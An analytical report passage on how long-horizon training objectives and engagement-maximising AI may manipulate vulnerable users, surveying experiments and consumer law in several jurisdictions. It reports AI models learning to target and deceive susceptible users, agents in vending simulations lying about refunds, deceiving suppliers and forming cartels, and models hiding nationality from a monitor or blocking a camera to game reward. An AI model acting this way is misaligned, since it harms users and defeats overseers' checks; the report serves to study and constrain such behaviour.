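A system can learn to exploit vulnerable people without a long commercial horizon. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took small, safety-trained language models and trained them further on feedback from simulated users asking for things like emotional support or help with a booking. The models learned to get good ratings by manipulating and deceiving users. One encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

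The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to this treatment. The models learned to recognise those users from what they wrote and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. More safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect in averages. If a model manipulates 2% of its users and treats the rest well, a random sample of 50 conversations will contain one bad case on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. The proportion of vulnerable users may be even smaller. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million people a week, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

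The feedback in this experiment came from within a single conversation, so the result counts against the claim that short horizons are safe, but it isn't evidence about whether a longer horizon would do better or worse. A longer horizon would have penalised the model if manipulated users later regretted the advice and left, and rewarded it if they came to depend on it. The users were simulated and the models were small by today's standards, so the experiment now matters mainly as an early demonstration that a model can learn to identify a vulnerable minority of users from ordinary feedback training, without being instructed to.

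### A year of running a vending machine

Companies increasingly give AI agents whole tasks to manage, and they can set an agent's horizon in its instructions. Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses, built a simulation in which a language model operates a vending machine. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee.

Early models struggled to stay in business. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run in *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model carefully tracked its stock and daily sales. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the vending machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and gave notice that it was closing the business. A model in that state can't carry out a long-term strategy, good or bad.

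Andon Labs later made the task more realistic. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that in the second version, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The score is based on money alone. The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after one year, which gives it a 365-day horizon with no discounting.

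By February 2026, models were good enough at this that how they treated customers mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017 on average, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 also lied to customers about refunds, in one case offering a customer $3.50 and then deciding not to pay it. In its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and wrote that it had saved hundreds of dollars.

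The argument that a long horizon encourages honest dealing assumes that customers remember how they were treated, so this result may not contradict it. In the original simulation, sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and product choice, not on how the machine's owner treated customers in the past. If the second version works the same way, cheating a customer loses no later sales, and refunds would not have been worth paying at any horizon. An agent that concluded this would have been right about its environment. In a real office, where people talk to each other, cheating customers would hurt a vending machine's sales sooner.

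The agents' dealings with suppliers and competitors depended more on the length of the horizon. Opus 4.6 falsely told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut. In a version of the test where several models compete, it organised a price-fixing cartel.

A cartel is only worthwhile to an agent that values future earnings. Suppose two machines each earn 10 a day by keeping prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 today, but the price war that follows leaves both with 5 a day. A myopic agent undercuts, and customers get cheaper drinks. Once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5, an effective horizon of two days, keeping to the cartel earns more. The longer horizon gives the agents a reason to deal fairly with each other, but it also keeps prices high for customers.

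Later models haven't improved steadily. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had also lied about paying refunds. The worst thing Opus 4.8 did was fix prices, and it did so less often. It also made less money, though this may have little to do with its better behaviour. At its highest setting, it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as its predecessor, so it lost track of more.

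The improvement didn't last. A month later, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 invented a rival quote to get a better price from a supplier. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

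Critics of the test object that telling a model to do whatever it takes invites this behaviour, and that a well-behaved model may bluff in a simulation as people do in a board game. That objection is reasonable if the model can reliably tell a simulation from real use and acts on the difference. A company that deploys an agent to increase profit would be relying on that ability. The objection also doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before and after it on much the same task, which suggests that a model's training can matter as much as the objective in its instructions.

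### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies varied only the horizon, and no one seems to have done so for a chatbot or a business agent. De Freitas and colleagues varied one message, Kirk and colleagues varied warmth and the number of conversations, and Cheng and colleagues varied flattery. OpenAI added one reward signal along with several other changes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one, but on simulated users whose preferences they had designed to be changeable.

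Vending-Bench would be the easiest to adapt. Andon Labs would only have to change "one year" in the instructions to a day, a week or a month, and give the simulated customers memories and somewhere else to shop. This would still test how a model follows an instruction, not how training it on longer-term rewards affects its behavior.

To test the effect of a longer horizon in a companion chatbot, a firm would have to train copies of the same model to increase the same quantity, such as minutes of use, over one evening for some copies and three months for others. It would then randomly assign users to the copies and track how they fared as well as how long they stayed. The three-month copies would need far more data, because each user supplies only one result every three months. Assigning lonely people to a system that might make them dependent on it also raises an ethical problem.

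Whether longer horizons protect users or deepen manipulation, the three-month copies should stop pleading at goodbyes, so counting manipulative farewells, as the audit of companion apps did, wouldn't show which view is right. If longer horizons protect users, the people who talk to these copies should also end up better off. If they deepen manipulation, the copies should become better at making people attached, and their users would stay longer without benefiting.

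## What the law requires of firms toward vulnerable consumers

A firm that plans years ahead has to allow for fines and lawsuits as well as lost customers. In the worked example with three strategies, an expected penalty above 5.9 would make honest service the better choice. How close real laws come to that depends on the size of their penalties, whom they count as vulnerable, whether they cover harm that builds up over months, and whether they restrict what a system maximises or only particular tactics.

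### European law already in force

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers every trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Article 5(3) adjusts this test for practices likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group whose members are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". A court then asks how the practice would affect the average member of that group. The trader must also have been able to foresee the effect.

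Debt, bereavement and loneliness aren't on that list. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission interprets the article more broadly, to cover vulnerability that comes from a person's situation, but the guidance doesn't bind courts. The directive's rules on aggressive practices can also cover these situations. Under Article 9, a court considers whether the trader exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, but only if the trader knew about the misfortune.

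The directive is easiest to apply when someone can point to a distorted decision, such as a purchase at a misleading price or a cancellation that the firm obstructed. A habit that forms over a year is harder to bring under it, because no single decision has to look distorted. In coordinated cross-border cases, national authorities must be able to impose fines of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

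The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative and exploitative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

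These bans are better suited than the directive to systems that learn slow strategies. Under the Act's recitals, harm can accumulate over time, and a firm can break either ban unintentionally, because the effect on behaviour is enough. According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance by gaming human feedback. That describes fairly well what happened to the small models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users.

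But the guidelines also exclude loneliness from Article 5(1)(b), on the grounds that anyone can be lonely and loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation. A firm that exploits people's loneliness can therefore break the Act only through Article 5(1)(a), which requires an authority to prove that the firm used a manipulative technique. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act wasn't designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. A breach of Article 5 can cost a firm up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

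Neither law restricts what a system may maximise. A firm can train a chatbot to increase minutes of use over a year, provided the chatbot doesn't use prohibited methods to do so.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive predates the attention economy and subscription-based digital services, and that the proposal would turn the directive's substance into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The Act is not yet law, and according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

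The most important change for engagement-driven products may be Article 3(3) of the proposal, which makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". The directive protects such decisions, but the most obvious examples are decisions to buy, pay or cancel. A firm could therefore argue that someone who spends a fourth hour with a chatbot on a flat subscription has made no transactional decision, because they pay nothing extra. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that Article 3(3) writes an existing interpretation of the directive into law. It would still make enforcement easier, because minutes and return visits, which many recommenders are built to increase, would plainly reflect decisions that a trader may not distort.

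The proposal also rewords the vulnerability test in Article 5(3). It keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), criticises the wording for no longer treating vulnerability as enough. She argues that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The new wording would clearly help someone recently bereaved, but it might not help someone who is lonely in the ordinary way, as many users of companion chatbots probably are.

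Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a similar ban on online platforms, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface. An annex lists ten dark patterns that would always be unlawful, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The drafters may have had pop-ups in mind, but a companion app that pleads with a user who has said goodbye twice arguably does the last of these.

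A list of tactics can fail against a system that learns, because a model still rewarded for long sessions may find a tactic that isn't on the list. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models", which implies that new ones will keep appearing. Under the proposal, the Commission could add to the list without new legislation, and Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital rules. Both would be useful, but the Commission could list a new tactic only after someone had noticed it.

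### An off switch for compulsive features

Article 17 comes closest to regulating dependence in adults. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so. The foreseeability test matters for AI because such features can emerge from a model without anyone designing them. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among the features covered.

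The Commission considered requiring firms to turn such features off by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this partly because the requirement might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted people to have to opt in. Respondents chose to take part, so this figure doesn't measure what Europeans in general want.

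An off switch leaves the default in place, so inertia works against using it, as it does against cancelling an unwanted subscription. Someone who scrolls compulsively would have to notice the problem, find the setting and resist turning the feature back on. The switch will probably work well for people who foresee their own lapses, but poorly for the users whose retention adds most to a long-horizon system's objective.

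The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, rejects the category altogether. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally apply to novels and television. The lack of a clear line is a problem for firms that have to decide which features need a switch. But consumer law doesn't generally depend on a medical diagnosis, and a pre-ticked box can distort a decision without making anyone ill. Article 17 also requires firms only to offer a choice, so the objection has less force here than it would against a ban.

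For subscriptions, the proposal addresses inertia more directly. Stanciuc reports that it would stop free trials from turning into paid plans unless the customer actively accepted, and would require firms to send reminders before renewals and let people cancel online in a few clicks. Each measure would reduce the extra revenue that a firm maximising lifetime value can earn from inattentive customers.

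The Commission could fine a firm up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements that affect much of the EU. In other coordinated cases, the maximum national fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures aren't available.

### Children and emotional dependency

The Commission had already proposed a separate law for minors, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. It too is only a proposal. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

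Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

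This proposal accounts for how slowly dependence forms. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and encourages them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, so a test that grades one reply at a time would pass them all. Over months, though, the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of on people.

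Article 14 would also stop a chatbot from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. That would remove much of what a system needs to carry out a strategy over many weeks. But continuity can also help a child, and Roeingh adds that a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts overnight would be dangerous. This is why the proposal makes an exception for safety.

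Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how firms train their models, which Roeingh regards as a gap because training can produce agreeable, humanlike behaviour. The duty to avoid creating dependency would still give a provider a reason to examine its training objective. But providers would have to predict when attachment will turn into dependency, and nobody has a settled test for that.

### Duties about outcomes in Britain

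British financial regulation focuses more on what happens to customers than any of these European rules do. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required banks, lenders, insurers and other regulated firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. One of its main rules is that firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm. The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone who, because of personal circumstances, is especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. Its surveys suggest that about half of British adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as poor health, low savings or a recent bereavement.

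Firms must also monitor outcomes and check whether vulnerable groups do worse than other customers. Even if a bank found that a struggling cardholder had a high lifetime value, the Duty would require it to find out whether customers in persistent debt were suffering foreseeable harm, and to act if they were.

The Duty therefore covers harm that accumulates. It affects the objective indirectly, because a firm has to change something if its objective keeps producing bad outcomes. The FCA can impose unlimited fines. Customers can't sue over a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Duty doesn't apply to chatbots, social media or shops, which is a large gap for this report.

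The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers traders in general. Under its rules on unfair practices, which have applied since April 2025, a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, as can their age, health or credulity. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court.

The same Act will require firms that sell subscriptions to make cancelling straightforward, offer cooling-off periods after free trials and long renewals, and, for typical monthly subscriptions, remind customers every six months that they are still paying. Parliament passed these rules in 2024, but the government postponed their start from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

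In the earlier example, the forgetful subscriber is worth 168 to the firm without reminders. If a reminder every sixth month lowers retention from 0.95 to 0.70 in that month alone, that value falls to about 106. By this rough estimate, the rule would remove over a third of the subscriber's value, but the firm would still have good reason not to send a reminder in the other five months.

### The United States

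The FTC relies mainly on a law that bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test doesn't list vulnerable groups or set a time limit, so it can in principle cover slow harm to lonely adults. For deception, the FTC considers how a practice would affect a reasonable member of the group it targets.

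The FTC usually can't obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of this general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the power the agency had most often used to recover money for consumers. Subscriptions are an exception because the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 allows penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The act requires sellers to get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, and the FTC relied on it in the Amazon Prime case.

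A stricter "click-to-cancel" rule never took full effect. The FTC adopted it in October 2024 to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The FTC has since begun work on a replacement.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to companion chatbots. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

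An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that provision, which came closest to regulating the objective, before they passed the bill. The remaining provisions require disclosures and safeguards that a company can add to a chatbot trained for engagement.

### China's rules on human-like AI

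In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft prohibited providers from designing these services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction and dependence. Binding rules followed in 2026.

The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship chatbots had to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, which would rule out most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found.

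The prohibition on design goals has a loophole when models learn from behaviour, because a firm that trains a model to increase minutes of use can honestly deny that dependence was its goal. The duty to look for dependence closes much of that loophole, since it applies whatever the firm intended. But it also requires the firm to monitor people's emotional state closely, which creates the information someone would need to exploit them. For enforcement, the draft relied mainly on warnings, orders to suspend a service, and penalties in other laws.

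### Action against companion apps

Authorities have so far pursued companion apps mostly over children and personal data. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and lacking effective age checks. It also opened an inquiry into how the company trained its model.

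In the United States, families have brought the best-known cases. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging among other things that the company designed its chatbots to make children dependent on them. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI that same month. A few weeks earlier, the company had stopped open-ended chats for users under 18, which suggests that the threat of liability can change a product before any court has ruled on liability.

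In September 2025 the FTC asked more directly about objectives, ordering seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

None of these actions produced a ruling that an adult's dependence on a chatbot, built up through individually harmless conversations, breaks the law.

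### A message at one in the morning

Suppose a companion app trains a model to choose when its chatbot messages users, and rewards it for the minutes they spend in the app over the following year. The model learns that some users stay longest if the chatbot messages them at one in the morning. Most of these users are lonely. The model identifies them from the timing and length of their earlier messages. It has no variable for loneliness, and nobody at the firm set it up to find lonely people. The chatbot's messages are short and friendly, such as "Still up?". After six months, some of these users are sleeping badly and have stopped seeing their friends.

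A model rewarded only for how long people use it tonight might well send the same messages, since lonely people would also stay longest tonight. The one-year objective gives the model an added reason to keep writing on nights when nobody replies, if doing so slowly builds a habit.

| Rule | Status | How it would apply if the users are adults |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Law | Possible breach, but loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability |
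| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Law | Breach if the timing counts as a manipulative technique and the harm is significant |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Users could probably switch the messages off, and a ban under Article 10 is possible |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | No protection, since it covers only minors |
| FCA Consumer Duty | Law in Britain | No protection, since the app isn't a financial service |
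| UK 2024 Act, unfair practices | Law | Possible breach, because circumstances can make someone vulnerable |
| FTC's unfairness power | Law in the US | Possible breach if users couldn't reasonably avoid the harm |
| California SB 243 | Law | No breach if the operator makes the required disclosures and has a suicide procedure |
| China's rules, as drafted | Rules followed in 2026 | The provider must look for dependence and intervene |

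Under the AI Act, the argument would be about whether choosing the hour at which to send a message is a technique. The system chooses it by testing when thousands of people find it hardest to stop talking. An authority could reasonably argue that this exploits tired people's weaker self-control and impairs their ability to decide whether to go on, even though the message isn't deceptive and a friend might send the same one. The authority would then have to link the messages to lost sleep and lost friendships in people who were already lonely. The firm's own experiments might be the best evidence, because comparison with a randomly chosen group that received no night messages would show what difference the messages made.

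In the United States, the firm would reply that anyone can mute notifications. This defence is good for most users but weak for those who have become dependent. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the firm might have a similar defence if users can turn the feature off. Domínguez de Olazábal therefore wants lawmakers to make clear that a feature can be unlawful manipulation even if people can turn it off.

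The result would change if the users were 14 or the firm were a lender. With children, the KIDS Act's limits on memory would probably keep the model from using the message history it used to find them. A British lender whose model had learned to offer loans at 1 a.m., because people borrow most then, would have to check whether those borrowers did worse than others. If they did, the lender couldn't defend itself by showing that each offer was accurate and polite.

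### Whether expected penalties are enough

Defenders of longer horizons can argue that none of these laws has to be perfect. A firm that looks only at this quarter will ignore a fine that may arrive in five years, but one that plans ahead will take it into account. They are right about delay, but the fine will deter the firm only if it is large and there is a fair chance of detection.

Let b be the extra profit per month from exploiting a customer, q the chance each month that an authority catches the firm, and F the fine for each exploited customer. Suppose that the firm then returns to honest service and pays the fine L months later. The value of exploitation, compared with honest service throughout, is

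$$\frac{b - q\,\gamma^{L} F}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

If the fine comes at once (L = 0), exploitation pays whenever b is greater than qF. The discount factor changes how much the firm gains or loses, but not which choice is better, because a longer horizon adds both months of profit and chances to get caught. With b = 10 and F = 1,000, exploitation stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 1% a month, however far ahead the firm looks.

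This changes if the fine is delayed. Suppose that q is 2% and the fine comes five years after detection. A firm that discounts money by 1% a month values the fine at 55% of its face value, so the expected cost is 11 a month and exploitation is slightly unprofitable. A myopic firm gives the fine no weight. Long delays happen, as in the Amazon Prime case.

The same firm might still exploit its customers if it leaves the decision to a system that maximises customer lifetime value. With 95% monthly retention, that system's γ is about 0.94, and a fine five years away counts for only 2.5% of its face value. The expected cost falls to 0.5 a month, far below the gain of 10. This γ is wrong for penalties, because the firm owes the fine even if the customer has left.

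Even that calculation assumes that someone has included the fine in the objective. If a model is trained on clicks, minutes and renewals, its data don't include fines, which the firm pays years later from a different budget. Penalties can affect such a model only if people expect them and change its reward, restrict its actions or choose a different version. A firm's lawyers may therefore look many years ahead while its recommender learns from sixty days of data.

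Capping fines at a share of turnover also limits deterrence. Suppose a practice adds profit equal to 2% of a firm's annual turnover for four years. The total gain, 8% of a year's turnover, would exceed the 6% maximum fine under the Digital Fairness Act, so the practice would be profitable even if the maximum fine were certain. If the chance of that fine were one in four, any practice that earned more than 1.5% of a year's turnover in total would be profitable on average. Refunds, damages, court orders and bad publicity add to the cost, and for some firms they will matter more than the fine.

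The argument is weakest on detection. An authority that opened a hundred ordinary test accounts might never receive one of the night messages, because the model sends them only to people who behave as lonely users do. The authority would need accounts with a convincing history of long, late conversations, and would have to maintain them for months. Complaints may not help either, since people attached to a chatbot seldom report it. If the firm penalised the model for complaints, the model might learn to write to people who don't complain.

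European law seems to have deterred firms only modestly so far. Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems* reports that a Commission review found existing consumer laws had only partly achieved their aims, and that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal blames the effort of proving each practice unfair under general tests. A blacklist should reduce that effort for common tricks. For less familiar tricks, EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* recommends shifting the burden of proof to the trader whenever manipulation is plausible. That would be a large change in the case of the night messages, because the authority doesn't have the firm's experiments.

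### Firms that avoid knowing who is vulnerable

Some of these rules apply only if a firm knows about a consumer's vulnerability, which gives it a reason not to find out. The 2005 directive's rules on aggressive practices cover the exploitation of a consumer's misfortune only if the trader is aware of it. Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban harmful personalised prices only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and Article 12 would set the same standard for advertising aimed at minors. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, neither article would oblige traders to process more data to find out. The blog adds that the Commission's preferred option included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which does not appear in Article 12.

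A reasonable objection to requiring firms to identify every lonely, indebted or depressed customer is that they would have to collect very sensitive information, which they could leak or misuse. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), from the data policy think tank CIPL, makes this objection to vulnerability rules.

But a firm can exploit vulnerable people without labelling them as vulnerable. The companion app's model has in effect sorted its users by loneliness, even though no employee could produce a list of lonely people. Sky Betting's models likewise identified RTM as a valuable customer without labelling him a problem gambler. Under a test based on what the firm knew, such a company would be treated more leniently than one that tried to measure vulnerability but did so badly.

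Rules based on foreseeability or effect avoid much of this problem. The test under Article 5(3) of the directive is what a trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee", and the AI Act's bans cover a system's effects whatever its provider knew. After several years of research on attachment to chatbots, a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen dependence among people who talk to a chatbot every night. The FCA's rules go further, since a financial firm breaches them if it doesn't check how vulnerable customers fare, even if those customers come to no harm. The firm can meet much of this duty with surveys and comparisons between groups, without labelling individual customers as vulnerable.

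## How a long-horizon objective can be constrained and tested

Before a system reaches any customer, a firm can also limit what the system gains from manipulation. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but under each one the system can still gain from some kind of manipulation, so the firm also needs tests that distinguish satisfied customers from trapped ones.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

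The foresight that a myopic system lacks can come from the people who supervise its training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system learns to choose the action a that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where s is the current situation, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. An action earns no credit for rewards that arrive after that step. In a companion app, the overseer would read each message and judge whether it was likely to be good for the user over the coming months. The score would leave out whether the user actually came back, so a message that slowly built a habit would earn nothing for the habit unless the overseer foresaw it and approved.

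In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it said the same figures left "very little disposable income". When trained with MONA instead, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

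In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues came close to varying only the horizon, though in a toy grid world. An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box falling in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. The agent became more likely to block the camera as its horizon lengthened. When the researchers made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera. This supports the case against long horizons, although the agent blocked a camera rather than deceiving a person.

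MONA can't prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as a guilt trip when the user says goodbye. Flattery is another example, and Farquhar and colleagues name it as a problem their method doesn't solve. The system also still gains by making an action look good to the overseer. And if the overseer is a marketing team that likes messages because they bring people back, the team's approval will encourage as much manipulation as the long-horizon objective did.

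The approval also has to be independent of real or simulated outcomes. When the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the loan model went back to encoding nationality. They see this as a warning about the kind of hindsight training that Liang and colleagues proposed. Approval in advance removes the reward for changing what a buyer wants, but the overseer may still believe a false claim about a television that hindsight would expose.

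A firm could also undo MONA's protection without changing the training. If it trains ten versions with MONA and releases the one with the best 90-day retention, it has selected for long-run effects that no overseer approved.

The main drawback is weaker performance, because the system can't learn a good strategy that its overseers fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and advised better monitoring instead.

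### Giving no credit for changes in the user

Another approach lets the system plan ahead but ignores any reward it gains by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be and a system could easily manipulate it. A person's political beliefs are an example. In simplified form, the system maximises

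$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, \bar z_t)\right]$$

where s is everything the system may influence and z̄ is the delicate part as it would have developed under some default, such as random recommendations.

In their toy example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective gets no credit for clearing the path, so it goes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with this objective would have no reason to turn someone into a jazz fan but could play jazz to someone who had become one. The "safe shift" penalty is stricter because it can also penalize the recommender for serving the new taste.

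Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They scored each recommender as if it had not influenced readers' interests, and used those scores to choose which recommenders to copy. Readers' interests then drifted more slowly, while the recommenders stayed about as accurate and training took less than 15% longer. A product team could in principle score competing versions of a chatbot the same way.

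However, the team would need to know how its users would have developed under the default, and experiments can't show this for effects more than one step ahead. So the team would have to rely on a model of its users, which may be wrong.

Removing the incentive doesn't always remove the harm. Even a recommender that chose at random changed what the simulated readers liked. If the articles that best suit someone's current views also radicalise them, a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still do it.

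Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated readers' interests as delicate but let the system build readers' loyalty, which seems reasonable for a news site. In a companion app, loyalty may be what needs protecting. Treating something as delicate also doesn't counter inertia. If the designers treated a forgetful subscriber's attention as delicate, the system would gain nothing by withholding a reminder, but it would have no reason to send one.

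### Asking people what they value

Firms can also replace some of the engagement signals in an objective with other signals, such as survey answers. A platform might ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and rank posts partly by those predictions. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held already used such surveys. One reported that predicted and actual answers typically correlated at about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers.

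Later tests suggest that surveys can be good for business. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a live test on 5.1% of a video app's traffic, in which training on questionnaire answers raised satisfaction, watch time and retention. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction from a similar change. According to Social Media Today, Meta's recommendations matched people's true interests 48.3% of the time before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. Because satisfaction and retention rose together, these results don't show which one the system would favour if they conflicted.

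A survey can also end up measuring retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) proposes asking people whether they intend to return, and presents it as an advantage that their answers predict next-day retention better than other surveys do. Someone dependent on an app could truthfully say they intend to come back.

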